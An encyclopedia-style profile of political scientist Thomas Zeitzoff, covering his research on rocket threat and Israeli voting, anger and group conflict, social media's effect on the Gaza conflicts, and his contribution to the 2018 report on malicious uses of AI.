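# Thomas Zeitzoff: Research on Political Violence, Social Media and the Malicious Use of AI

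## Training, academic posts and early research on exposure to violence

Thomas Zeitzoff is a political scientist at American University in Washington, D.C. He studies why people fight, how leaders rally supporters for conflict or peace, and how social media affects both. Most of his work concerns political violence, the use or threat of force for political ends, from riots and terrorism to war. He draws largely on political psychology, the study of how emotion, identity and perception shape political attitudes and behaviour.

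People who follow artificial intelligence are more likely to know Zeitzoff from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors on how people might use AI to cause harm. He contributed to its section on politics. His degrees are in economics and politics, not computing, but this background is relevant because any forecast about automated propaganda rests on assumptions about people, such as whether fear affects how they vote or whether anger over an old riot makes another more likely. Zeitzoff had been working on questions like these since about the time of his doctorate, mostly in Israel.

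### Degrees and posts

According to American University, Zeitzoff earned a BA in economics (2007) and an MA in political economy (2008) from Washington University in St. Louis, then an MA (2010) and a PhD (2013) in politics from New York University. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton.

American University hired Zeitzoff from Princeton in 2014 as an assistant professor in the Department of Justice, Law and Criminology, part of its School of Public Affairs. The school called him "an expert on terrorism" in its hiring notice, *New Faculty Set to Join SPA*. That September, the university counted him among 23 new tenured and tenure-track professors in *Building the Knowledge Network* (2014).

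An undated biography on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists Zeitzoff as an assistant professor. He is listed as an associate professor on Political Violence At A Glance, a conflict research blog to which he contributed 13 posts between October 2015 and February 2023, and on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. None of these biographies gives the year of his promotion.

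His faculty page at American University gives his title as "Professor" in the heading but "associate professor" in the biography. The biography is probably out of date, because it describes a book on violent rhetoric as work in progress, while a note further down the page lists that book as published in 2023. The page also shows his courses for 2024–25, so he most likely became a full professor by around that academic year.

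### How he works

Zeitzoff has done fieldwork and survey research in Israel, Mexico, Georgia, Ukraine and Turkey, with methods from social psychology and behavioural economics. He also uses large-N analysis, the statistical study of many cases, such as every town in a region across several elections.

An ordinary survey can show that people who lived through violence hold different views from people who did not, but not that the violence changed their views. The two groups may have differed beforehand, or people with other views may have moved away. A survey experiment partly solves this problem by randomly giving respondents different texts or questions, so that differences in their answers can be traced to what they were given. Questionnaire answers may still be a poor guide to what respondents would do, so researchers also use games to observe behavior.

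In a behavioural game, participants make a small decision with real money. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to another. If players give less to strangers from a rival ethnic group than to strangers from their own, the gap measures discrimination that costs money to express. Experimental economists developed such games mainly with students in university laboratories. A "lab in the field" study takes the game to people who have lived through the conflict being studied. Sam Whitt and Rick Wilson ran a dictator game of this kind in postwar Bosnia, and *More Than Just Hurdles* (Zeitzoff 2019) cites their work.

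That article appeared in a symposium on fieldwork in the Middle East and North Africa. Its subtitle, *How Fieldwork Difficulties Provide Insights into Conflict*, is also its thesis. For example, if residents of one neighbourhood refused to speak to an interviewer from the other side, the refusals would spoil the sample, but the researcher would also learn something about relations between the two neighbourhoods.

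### Rocket range and the Israeli vote

The best documented of Zeitzoff's early studies is *Terrorism and Voting* (Getmansky and Zeitzoff, 2014), which examines how the threat of terrorism affects elections. It relies on rocket fire from the Gaza Strip, which Palestinian armed groups have aimed at southern Israel since 2001, rather than on an experiment. Zeitzoff wrote it with Anna Getmansky, then a lecturer at the Interdisciplinary Center Herzliya in Israel, and it appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, a leading political science journal.

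The effect of rocket threat on voting is hard to measure because threatened towns are not a random selection. Towns close to Gaza differ from Tel Aviv in income, religion and much else, so a difference in how they vote is weak evidence that rockets caused it. Following one town over time is also unreliable, since the whole country may swing to the right between two elections for reasons unrelated to rockets. Counting the rockets that land in each town doesn't solve the problem, because the people who fire them choose where to aim and may prefer some towns for reasons that also affect how those towns vote.

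Getmansky and Zeitzoff therefore looked at rocket range. The early rockets could reach little beyond Sderot and other places near the Gaza boundary, but by the war of winter 2008–09 rockets were landing in Ashdod and Beersheba, much further away. Whether a town was within range at a given election depended on its distance from Gaza and the technology of the day, not on its residents' politics. Economists call such variation exogenous because it comes from outside the thing under study. It lets researchers treat a town's entry into range somewhat as if it were random.

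The underlying comparison subtracts one change from another:

effect = (change in right-wing share in towns that came into range) − (change in right-wing share in towns still out of range)

In an invented example, the right-wing share rises from 50 to 57 per cent in towns that have just come into range, and from 48 to 51 per cent in towns that remain safe. If the three-point rise in the safe towns reflects the national mood, the remaining four of the seven points in the other towns are the effect of coming into range. The different starting levels don't affect the result, because the calculation uses only the changes.

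Getmansky and Zeitzoff found that the right-wing vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in localities within rocket range. In Israel, "left" and "right" refer mainly to positions on the conflict with the Palestinians, and voters who feel threatened may turn to parties that promise a harder line.

The effect of 2 to 6 points is on the right's vote share in towns within rocket range, not on its national share. If those towns held a tenth of the electorate, the effect would add 0.2 to 0.6 points nationally, less than the about 0.8 points that correspond to one seat in Israel's 120-member parliament. As the rockets' range grew, the same local effect would have added more to the national share, but the growth also left fewer towns out of range for comparison.

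The comparison assumes that without the rockets, voting in both groups of towns would have changed in parallel, which nobody can check directly. Anything else that happened to towns near Gaza at about the time they came into range could bias the result. For example, some of the settlers Israel removed from Gaza in 2005 moved to nearby communities, where their votes could be mistaken for an effect of the rockets. The comparison could also understate that effect if news of the attacks pushed voters in safe towns to the right as well. A rise in a town's right-wing vote share also doesn't show whether people changed their minds, turnout on the right increased, or left-wing families left.

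Earlier research pointed the same way. Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, found that a terror attack in a locality within three months of an election raised support for the right there by 1.35 percentage points. Getmansky and Zeitzoff's estimate of 2 to 6 points is larger, but the difference doesn't show that threat matters more than attacks. Berrebi and Klor measured the right's share of the vote for the two main blocs and estimated the effect of an attack shortly before polling day, while Getmansky and Zeitzoff estimated the effect of living within range, a condition that can last for years.

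Getmansky and Zeitzoff added the claim that "the mere threat of an attack affects voting", whether or not a rocket lands. Elster (2019) disputed this in *Rockets and votes*, which studied the same attacks but measured exposure by the number of property damage claims in each locality, across elections from 1999 to 2015. An additional thousand claims in a locality raised the right bloc's vote share by about 4 points. The effect was stronger for recent attacks, for a town's initial exposure and in towns closer to Gaza. Elster concluded that actual exposure to rocket fire, rather than mere threat, drove the results.

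Both studies find that rockets move votes to the right, but they explain the shift differently. In a conference presentation of the work, Elster noted that the effect might reflect the damage, the threat, or both, and singled out the 2014 article as an attempt to address the question by using rocket range. But towns within range face the threat and may also be damaged, so a simple comparison with towns out of range doesn't separate the two effects. Towns that were within range but escaped damage offer a better test. If threat alone is enough, they should shift to the right like the other towns in range, and if Elster is right, they should look like the towns out of range.

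Elster's measure is more fine-grained because it distinguishes towns that rockets hit many times from towns that were only within range. But damage claims are an imperfect proxy for the severity of attacks, since a rocket that lands in an open field can send a whole town to the shelters without producing a single claim. The finding that rocket fire helped the right is still well supported, unlike the stronger claim about threat alone.

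A vote for the right also doesn't necessarily mean a harder view of the conflict. Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, in *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), found that attacks made Israelis more likely to vote for right-wing parties and also, up to a point, more willing to give up territory. Both could be true because the right-wing parties had moved to the left. Election returns alone can't distinguish a change in voters' opinions from a change in the parties' positions.

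### Anger and conflict in the field

Voting data don't measure the emotions through which rocket fire is supposed to affect votes. Leonie Huddy, Stanley Feldman and Erin Cassese, whose work Getmansky and Zeitzoff cite, studied American opinion on the Iraq war and found that angry people were more likely to support it and anxious people less likely. Whether a threat makes people more hawkish may therefore depend on whether it makes them angry or afraid.

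Zeitzoff studied anger in a lab-in-the-field experiment in southern Israel, a region under threat from rockets. The resulting paper, *Anger, Exposure to Violence, and Intragroup Conflict* (*Political Psychology*, 2014), examines conflict among people on the same side. An outside threat might bind a community together, or it might make people quicker to turn on their neighbours.

One tool for measuring conflict in the literature that Zeitzoff cites is the power-to-take game. Two players each have some money, say 10 dollars. The first announces what share of the second player's money he will take. Before he takes it, the second player may destroy any part of her own 10 dollars. If he announces 70 per cent and she does nothing, she keeps 3 dollars and he gains 7. If she destroys all of it, she loses her 3 dollars and he gains nothing. A player who cared only about money would never destroy any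 if she stood to keep some, so the amount she destroys shows how much she will pay to punish him.

A study that combines anger with exposure to violence joins two very different quantities. A researcher can induce anger in some participants, chosen at random, and leave the others in a neutral state. Nobody can assign rocket fire. In symbols, a design of this kind estimates something like

Y = a + b·Anger + c·Exposure + d·(Anger × Exposure)

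where Y is hostile behaviour in the game. With no exposure, the effect of anger is b, and random assignment allows a causal reading of it. The term c compares people from heavily and lightly attacked places, who may differ in many other ways, including in who chose to stay. The term d is the one that matters most for a theory of how violence leaves its mark, because it shows whether anger works differently on people who have been under fire. It is also easy to over-read. The researcher knows that anger had a larger or smaller effect in one group than in the other, but exposure to rockets may not be the reason.

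Zeitzoff then studied relations between groups in Acre, a city in northern Israel with both Jewish and Palestinian citizens. Rioting broke out there in October 2008 after an Arab resident drove through a mostly Jewish neighbourhood on Yom Kippur, when Jews in Israel refrain from driving. Scholars had long supposed that anger over past conflict contributes to later conflict. In *Anger, legacies of violence, and group conflict*, Zeitzoff (2018) observed that few had tested this with an experiment on a representative sample in a place where the stakes were high. He recruited participants in proportion to Acre's population and ethnic make-up, randomly assigned them to conditions, and used a game from behavioural economics to measure how anger over the past affected dealings between the groups.

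The sampling improves on experiments with students or volunteers, who may be calmer or more trusting than their neighbours. It allows conclusions about Acre's residents in general, though not about people in cities with a different history. But the game still differs from a riot, because participants decide alone, for modest sums, with no crowd or rumours to influence them. Anger that a researcher induces in one sitting may also be weaker than a grievance someone has carried for years. Daphna Canetti-Nisim and colleagues, whom Zeitzoff cites, offer a rival account of how violence affects people. They argued from Israeli survey data that exposure to terrorism causes psychological distress, that distress heightens the sense of threat, and that this in turn hardens attitudes towards minorities. If they are right, people can become more hostile without being angry, and an experiment that manipulates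 only anger would miss the effect.

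## How social media changes the conduct of conflict

As a doctoral student, Zeitzoff found that reports people sent out of Gaza by phone and internet during the 2008–09 war could show how the two sides reacted to each other from hour to hour. Most conflict datasets weren't detailed enough for this, and many held little more than a count of deaths for each country and year. Voting data couldn't show it either, because elections take place years apart.

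### Hour-by-hour data from Gaza

*Using Social Media to Measure Conflict Dynamics* (Zeitzoff 2011) scores, for every hour of the war, the intensity of Israel's actions against Hamas, the Palestinian group then governing Gaza, and of Hamas's actions against Israel. Many of the events came from an Al Jazeera project. Reporters and civilians sent it eyewitness reports by text message, email or web form, and the Twitter feed AJGaza published each report with a time stamp. Zeitzoff checked the time stamps against Reuters, the United Nations and the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. He told iRevolutions, a blog on technology in crises, that they were usually within a few minutes of the event.

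The study used Twitter for reports of events, and didn't depend on what its users thought about them. It would miss any attack that nobody reported. Allan Dafoe and Jason Lyall, in *From cell phones to conflict?* (2015), showed how serious this problem can be. Several studies had found more violence in places with mobile phone coverage, but they had counted violence from news reports, and phones make it easier for news to get out. When the political scientist Nils Weidmann repeated the analysis for Afghanistan, phone coverage was associated with more violence in news reports but not in US military records. A similar bias could affect the Gaza scores if, for example, fighting cut off power or phone service and fewer reports got out when violence was at its peak. Using several sources reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

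### Vector autoregression

To find out how each side responded to the other, Zeitzoff used a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model in which each of several quantities is predicted from the recent past of all of them. With two sides and one hour of memory, it consists of two equations:

I(t) = a₁ + b₁·I(t−1) + c₁·H(t−1) + u₁(t)

H(t) = a₂ + b₂·I(t−1) + c₂·H(t−1) + u₂(t)

I(t) is the intensity of Israel's actions in hour t, and H(t) is the intensity of Hamas's. In the first equation, I(t) is the sum of a constant, some carry-over from Israel's actions in the previous hour, a reaction to Hamas's actions in the previous hour, and a surprise, u, that the past doesn't predict. The second equation does the same for Hamas. A model that includes earlier hours adds terms for t−2, t−3 and so on.

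The coefficient c₁ measures Israel's reaction to Hamas an hour later, and b₂ measures Hamas's reaction to Israel, but neither gives the whole response, because each action sets off others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₁ = 0.5, c₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.3, and that I and H measure departures from the average, so that the constants drop out. Hamas launches a surprise attack of intensity 10 while Israel is at zero. An hour later, Israel is at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and Hamas is at 0.3 × 10 = 3. In the second hour, Israel is at 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 and Hamas is at 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.7. The numbers keep shrinking, and Israel's responses over all the hours after the attack add up to about 14.8, a total that researchers call the cumulative response. If Israel makes the surprise attack instead, Hamas's cumulative response is only about 7.4.

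Zeitzoff compared responses before and after two turning points, the entry of Israeli ground troops and the UN Security Council's vote for a ceasefire on 8 January 2009. The published results differ from those in an earlier working paper that iRevolutions summarised:

| | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's response after the invasion | about three times as large | about twice as large |
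| Hamas's response after the invasion | down about 17 per cent | about twice as large |
| Israel's response after the UN vote | down about 30 per cent | cut in half |
| Hamas's response after the UN vote | down about 20 per cent | slightly up |

In both versions, Israel responded more strongly after the invasion and less strongly after the vote. The results for Hamas changed direction between versions at both points, which suggests that they depend heavily on how the researcher scores events or sets up the model, so the finding for Israel is safer. But it doesn't prove that the vote restrained Israel, which may have been close to finishing what it set out to do.

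### Mapping the argument between Iran and Israel

Zeitzoff's next study, *Using social media to measure foreign policy dynamics* (Zeitzoff, Kelly and Lotan 2015), treated Twitter as a record of opinion. He worked with John Kelly, of the network analysis company Graphika, and the data scientist Gilad Lotan to examine online discussion of the dispute between Iran and Israel. They used records of who follows whom on Twitter to map the discussion in several languages, and added data from Iranian and Arabic blogs. Accounts that follow many of the same people appear close together on such a map. If the clusters match known political camps, the map provides some evidence about offline politics.

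The English and Farsi networks reflected real policy positions and the main divisions between them, but the Hebrew network did not. The prominence of the issue also differed between Farsi and Arabic. Weidmann edited the journal issue in which the article appeared, and in his introduction, *Communication, technology, and political conflict* (Weidmann 2015), he presented it as a demonstration that Twitter can be used to study policy debates beyond the English-speaking world. The Hebrew result calls for more caution, because a researcher who had checked only the English and Farsi networks would have had good reason to trust the inaccurate Hebrew one.

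### International support in the 2012 Gaza conflict

In November 2012 Israel and Hamas fought again, for 179 hours (about a week). The Israeli military announced the operation with a tweet, and both sides then reported their attacks online in close to real time (Myre, 2012, *Israel, Hamas Battle Becomes A Twitter War*). But *Gaza Conflict and Role of Social Media* (2012), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called claims that social media played a revolutionary role "dubious assertions".

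Zeitzoff tested whether the online audience affected the fighting. It plausibly could, because neither side controls which pictures get out, and footage of civilian deaths can turn foreign publics, and then their governments, against the side responsible. Weidmann calls this the audience effect. Rebels have even more reason to seek foreign support, since they are usually weaker than the government they fight. *Manifesto in 140 Characters or Fewer* analyses the Libyan rebels' use of social media in 2011 as a form of diplomacy.

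For *Does Social Media Influence Conflict?* (Zeitzoff 2018), he again built hourly data on each side's actions, this time from hundreds of thousands of tweets and from news liveblogs, according to American University's *New Research Reveals Influence of Social Media on Modern Warfare*. He added hourly measures of international support for each side on social media, and the actions of the United States, Egypt and the United Nations. In simplified form, the equation for Israel becomes

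I(t) = a + b·I(t−1) + c·H(t−1) + d·S(t−1) + g·D(t−1) + u(t)

where S is online support and D stands for what the outside powers did. The question is whether d differs from zero, and whether it is larger than g.

The full model is a Bayesian structural VAR. "Structural" means that the model includes assumptions about which quantities can affect which others within the same hour. An air strike at 2:10 can set off a surge of tweets by 2:30, and the equation above, which looks back a full hour, would miss the connection. "Bayesian" means that the estimates combine the data with a starting assumption about likely values, which helps when a model has many unknowns and few observations. For example, with an invented seven series and six hourly lags, each equation would have 42 coefficients besides the constant, and only 173 usable hours from which to estimate them.

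Zeitzoff found that shifts in online public support reduced the intensity of the conflict between Israel and Hamas. Israel changed its conduct more in response than Hamas did, perhaps because it relies more on governments whose voters were following the conflict. Online support also had a greater effect than the United States, Egypt or the United Nations.

That ranking is surprising because Egypt brokered the ceasefire. One explanation is that an hourly model more easily detects the effects of things that change hourly. Opinion on Twitter changes throughout the day, while diplomacy may take several days to work and may happen in phone calls that liveblogs don't record. The ranking is also relative, so it doesn't mean that online support had a large effect in absolute terms.

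### Tweets as a measure of support

Counts of hashtags, the labels by which users group posts on a topic, can be very lopsided. Early in the 2012 conflict, #GazaUnderAttack had 120,000 mentions and #Pillarofdefense had 808, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Israel and Gaza Are Now at War Both Online and in Reality*. The first was a cry for help that civilians and sympathisers took up, while the second was Israel's name for its military operation, so the ratio of about 150 to one does not measure how much the world favoured the Palestinians.

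A VAR is less exposed to this problem than a simple count, because it uses changes from hour to hour. If pro-Israeli users always tweet less, that constant gap does little to distort the results. Who is behind a change still matters. *Covering the Coverage* (2014), from the Middle East research group MERIP, noted that over three quarters of Twitter accounts were outside the United States, so hashtags were a poor guide to American opinion. Zeitzoff wanted to measure international audiences, so the objection doesn't invalidate his measure, but it does weaken the argument that Israel held back because tweets reflected opinion in the United States, the country whose backing it most needed.

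The two sides also produced some of the social media activity themselves. MERIP's *Inside Israel's Twitter War Room* (2012) described how the Israeli military's new media team had drafted messages and gathered statistics in advance so that it could answer critics immediately. If such a campaign prompts supporters to post, the army whose behaviour the researcher is trying to explain has caused part of the rise in "support".

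### Whether timing can show cause

A VAR shows that one thing regularly comes before another, but Zeitzoff's finding also requires that the first cause the second, and something else could drive both. A strike that kills a family might turn opinion on Twitter against Israel and, in the same hour, prompt an angry call from Washington. If Israel then eases off because of the call, the tweets may look like the cause in the model. Time of day could also create a misleading link if both the fighting and the posting follow a daily rhythm. Leaders who have already decided to wind down an operation may also say so publicly, and opinion could then shift before the strikes stop.

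Dafoe and Lyall wrote before the 2018 article came out, but much of their advice applies to it. They warned that including past values of the outcome in a model, the standard way to deal with observations that depend on one another, can introduce bias where there was none. They recommended running models with and without those past values, and repeating the analysis on coarser data. Both are difficult here, because a VAR is built from past values, and the 179 hours of data span less than eight days, so grouping them by day would leave very few observations.

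Their other, more practical suggestion was that researchers look for direct evidence, often from documents or interviews, of how an effect comes about. They complained that some studies made technology's effects look almost "magical". There is a little evidence of this kind for 2012. Zeitzoff writes in *Tweets of Contention* (2017) that the Israeli military tracked its own support by comparing mentions of #GazaUnderAttack with mentions of #IsraelUnderFire. So the information did reach the military, but this doesn't show whether anyone called off a strike because of it. Testimony from the officers who chose the targets would do more to settle that than a better model.

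Another way to establish cause is to use variation from an outside source, as Getmansky and Zeitzoff did with rocket range. In *Reading Twitter in the Newsroom*, Hatte, Madinier and Zhuravskaya used internet outages in Israel and the Palestinian territories, which reduce the number of posts from witnesses. They found that these posts change the amount, tone and content of traditional media coverage of the conflict. Their design is stronger than Zeitzoff's, but they studied effects on news coverage rather than military action. Their findings support one link in his argument, that witnesses' posts affect what foreign audiences see.

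### Four points about social media and conflict

By 2017 there were many studies like these, and they disagreed about whom social media helps. Optimists called it a "liberation technology" for protesters, while pessimists saw a new tool for dictators. *How Social Media Is Changing Conflict* (Zeitzoff 2017), which the 2018 AI report later cited, argued that both views were too simple and proposed a four-point framework.

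The first change is that social media makes communication cheaper. Governments used to have a near monopoly on polished propaganda, but now a rebel group can produce its own. In Syria's civil war, insurgents including Islamic State (ISIS) used social media to spread their message, and many groups used the resulting news coverage to raise money on Facebook and Twitter. In this account, social media gave challengers a way to reach an audience but didn't replace traditional media. Social media is cheap for governments too, and Peace Science Digest's *How Social Media is Changing Conflict* notes that regimes can use fake accounts to simulate broad support.

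The article's second point is that social media spreads information faster. News organisations compete to be first, so a false story can spread before anyone has checked it, but evidence of a massacre can reach the world just as quickly. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 is one of the article's main examples of a conflict in which social media played a part. *'We Want You To Be A Proud Boy'* (Barrett, Jackson and Hendrix, 2024) recounts how Russian military intelligence spread disinformation there using invented personas on Facebook and its Russian equivalent, VKontakte.

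Third, rivals adapt to each other. The Chinese government has paid thousands of people, known as the 50-cent army, to drown out awkward topics with other posts. Research by Anita Gohdes, which Weidmann summarises, suggests that the Syrian government shut down the internet before large military operations, when its opponents most needed to coordinate. When governments and companies began to watch the main platforms, dissidents and ISIS supporters moved to encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. An advantage for either side may therefore be temporary, and findings from one year may not hold the next.

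The last point is that social media gives scholars new data, which Zeitzoff later used in *Nasty Politics*, his 2023 book on hostile rhetoric. But the people in a conflict can also see this data and may act on it, as the Israeli military's hashtag tracking suggests. This complicates research, because if commanders watch a measure of opinion, their opponents have a reason to inflate it.

The framework's four points are a useful checklist for researchers, but they make a weak theory because they don't predict which side will gain the advantage in a given conflict. If social media can help either side, depending on how each adapts, then almost any outcome is consistent with the framework. Dafoe and Lyall had asked for theories that specify the conditions under which an effect grows, shrinks or reverses, and that make predictions a rival theory would not.

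### The review of "War in 140 Characters"

Zeitzoff was similarly cautious about a more dramatic account, the journalist David Patrikarakos's *War in 140 Characters* (2017), which argued that social media had given individuals and networks power at the expense of traditional media and the state. Patrikarakos conceived the book while reporting from eastern Ukraine, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. In his own review, *The Coming Conflicts Will Be Tweeted* (2018), Zeitzoff praised the book's portraits, including those of a Palestinian teenager who tweeted from Gaza under attack and the young Israeli soldiers who ran their army's social media accounts. But he thought that portraits couldn't support the book's five large claims.

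Zeitzoff wrote that traditional media hierarchies had survived because news companies had absorbed users' material and platforms that promote popular posts concentrate attention on a few accounts. He argued that the state had not withered either, using China as his main counterexample. In response to the claim that social media worsens polarisation and spreads misinformation, he pointed out that American polarisation is older than social media and that false stories in the 2016 election had reached mainly a small group of Donald Trump's supporters.

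Zeitzoff found the claim that social media has changed how wars are fought the hardest to judge, because testing it requires knowing how a given war would have gone without social media. He chose as the best research on the question a study of Ukraine and Syria by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, who found that cyber activities produced no discernible change in battlefield behaviour. This is an odd choice, because hacking an enemy's systems is different from swaying a foreign audience. His own article on the 2012 conflict, which he mentioned only in passing, had found that the audience did matter.

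The fifth claim was that the world had become more prone to large-scale conflict than at any time since 1945. Zeitzoff called it the weakest and replied that war deaths were at all-time lows. That reply is much less convincing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the later wars in the Middle East. His narrower objection, that social media would not be a primary cause of such wars, still holds.

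### Later evidence and access to data

Researchers have since come closer to agreeing that social media contributes to political violence, but they still disagree about how much. Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that extremists often exploit platforms to facilitate intimidation and violence, but found no evidence that social media is the primary cause. They interviewed Zeitzoff and counted him among the sceptics. "There is an effect," he told them; "it's about the effect's size." He said that it is hard to separate the effects of social media from those of cable television, poverty or social instability.

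The 2026 war with Iran brought a new form of competition for foreign sympathy. *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tracked about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian diplomats and officials. From the 50 days before the war began to the 50 days after, their posts rose from about 10,500 to 40,000, and the likes they received rose from about 660,000 to 22 million. Likes per post rose from about 63 to 550, so more posting doesn't fully explain the growth in likes. ISD suggested that the accounts had changed perceptions of Iran from a repressive theocracy to a witty underdog. Likes are weak evidence for that, because they don't show who the users were or what they thought before, and some may have come from people who already opposed the war.

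Studies on the scale of Zeitzoff's have become harder to do. Dafoe and Lyall were already worried in 2015 that private companies controlled the data, and cited a prominent study of phone coverage that others couldn't directly replicate because the data's owner forbade sharing. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many academics used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to open some data to qualified researchers, but only for work on risks within the EU, which may not cover a study of how an army elsewhere responds to its critics. ISD's project shows that researchers can still track a known list of accounts, but measuring the mood of a worldwide audience hour by hour, as Zeitzoff did for 2012, requires much broader access.

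## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 21 February. The report covers how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause harm. Miles Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Zeitzoff was one of their 24 co-authors. The others included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who later co-founded Anthropic, as well as computer security researchers and specialists on autonomous weapons.

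### The workshop and the scope of the report

The report grew out of a two-day workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences. A smaller group met the next day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. The workshop followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

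Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, and physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with drones. Political security is a society's ability to hold truthful, free and productive public discussion and carry out just policies.

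The report covers only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years (by about early 2023). It leaves out indirect harms, such as mass unemployment, and unintended dangers, such as developers neglecting safety in a race with rivals.

In all three domains, attackers usually have to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each of them, because tailoring takes skilled labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a propagandist has $10,000. A form letter costs 1 cent to send and changes one mind in 100,000, so the money buys a million letters and changes 10 minds. A personal message costs $5 to write and changes one mind in 1,000, so the money buys 2,000 messages and changes 2 minds. If software can write the personal message for 1 cent, the same budget changes 1,000 minds.

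The argument assumes that tailored messages work better than generic ones, and that they will keep working once everybody receives dozens of them. A fraudster can check both assumptions by counting the victims who pay, but it is much harder for a propagandist to find out whether a message changed a vote.

### Zeitzoff's part

The title page lists the authors in order of contribution, and Zeitzoff is ninth of 26. According to American University's *Report Raises Risks of Artificial Intelligence Playing Out in Political Reality*, he contributed expertise to the section on politics. The opening paragraph of that section cites his 2017 article on social media and conflict where it mentions the role of social media in elections, protests and foreign policy. Neither the report nor the university identifies any passage as his.

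Zeitzoff probably didn't attend the workshop. He isn't on the list of participants in Appendix A of the report, though 16 of the 26 authors are, including all eight named before him. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to the attendees and to "additional domain experts", and Zeitzoff may have been one of these experts. But people who only commented on drafts seem to have received thanks in the acknowledgements rather than authorship, so his place among the authors suggests that he did more than comment.

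Neither the report nor the university's announcement explains how Zeitzoff came to be involved. The most likely link is Allan Dafoe, the seventh author, who did attend the workshop. Dafoe and Jason Lyall wrote the closing article of the 2015 journal issue in which Zeitzoff, Kelly and Lotan published their study of the Iran–Israel debate. According to Weidmann's introduction, the issue grew out of two meetings in 2013, one at a convention in San Francisco and one at Yale, where Dafoe held a post by the time of the Oxford workshop. Dafoe would therefore have known Zeitzoff's work, and the two may have met, but any suggestion that Dafoe recommended him is a guess.

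The report also says that "many disagreements" remain among its authors, without listing any, and that workshop participants don't necessarily endorse all the findings. It would therefore be a mistake to quote a sentence from it as Zeitzoff's opinion, even one from the section on politics.

### The argument about political security

That section starts from a view close to the one in Zeitzoff's 2017 article, that social media helps both governments and their opponents. Armies and intelligence agencies can use it to monitor public sentiment, while protesters in Egypt and Ukraine or rebels in Libya can use it to reach sympathisers abroad. The report expected AI to speed up these trends and create some new ones.

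In 2018, many bots, meaning accounts run wholly or partly by software, still followed very simple rules or depended on a person who managed a large number of them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that better language software would let one operator run more accounts, each more convincing. The operator could then make an opinion look more popular than it is, or carry out a "denial-of-information attack" by burying accurate information under false or distracting posts.

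The evidence that bots persuade anyone was weaker. The report states in one paragraph that bots had already shown they could influence political beliefs, and in the next that it was unclear how far they succeed in shaping public opinion. One of its main examples of effective automated text came from computer crime. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and a high share of targets clicked on the link. This is weak evidence about political opinions, because a click takes only a moment's curiosity, while people hold political opinions for years and often share them with everyone they know.

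The second step concerns forged video. A recording could usually settle an argument about what had happened, and investigators had used recordings to document war crimes in Syria. The report said that authentication was still ahead of forgery, but predicted that this would change. People would then believe some forgeries, and anyone caught on a genuine recording could more easily dismiss it as fake. While the report was being written, users of the website Reddit began to post "deepfakes", videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's.

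*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also argues that fake accounts and videos may lead people to distrust everything online, even if they persuade nobody. This distrust benefits regimes that want truth to mean whatever the authorities claim, as well as groups that do well in low-trust societies. This version of the argument is more robust because it doesn't require propaganda to change anyone's mind, but the report supports it only with reasoning and offers no data.

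Researchers had already used public social media profiles to predict details of people's personalities, and thought they might be able to predict depression. The report concluded from this that AI might let a group target its persuasion, sending the right message at the right moment to a wavering voter or a potential terrorist recruit. This inference has a gap, because a propagandist can know that someone is anxious without knowing which message will persuade them. Anxiety and anger can push opinion in opposite directions, as Huddy, Feldman and Cassese found for the Iraq war, so a frightening message could easily have the opposite of its intended effect.

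The last step was surveillance. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens but couldn't afford the staff to use it. AI reduces that cost by selecting what human agents look at. It can map who communicates with whom to identify the likely leaders of a dissident group, or pick a few important clips from thousands of hours of video.

The report illustrates this with a short story about a man named Avinash, who is angry about corruption. He writes long posts urging people to protest and buys some smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The next day a police officer arrests him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him, and tells him that he can't argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

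Even a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that a city of 10 million people contains 100 who are planning violence, and that the system classifies 99.9 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless correctly. It flags all or nearly all of the 100, but also 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Only about one in 100 of those it flags is dangerous. This makes the system close to useless to a democratic police force as grounds for arrest, though a government that wants to frighten people out of protesting might not mind the errors.

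Zeitzoff's earlier work is closest to the steps on fake accounts and surveillance, since his 2017 article covered both. The step on forged video is more loosely connected to his study of the 2012 Gaza conflict, in which foreign audiences affected the fighting. If those audiences stopped believing footage of civilian deaths, they might put less pressure on the army responsible. The report relies on other researchers' work for the claim that profiles reveal personality.

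### The proposed defences

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged that none of the existing defences had solved the problem, and that most of its proposals were for democracies. It said that preventing authoritarian governments from making full use of AI seemed "even more daunting".

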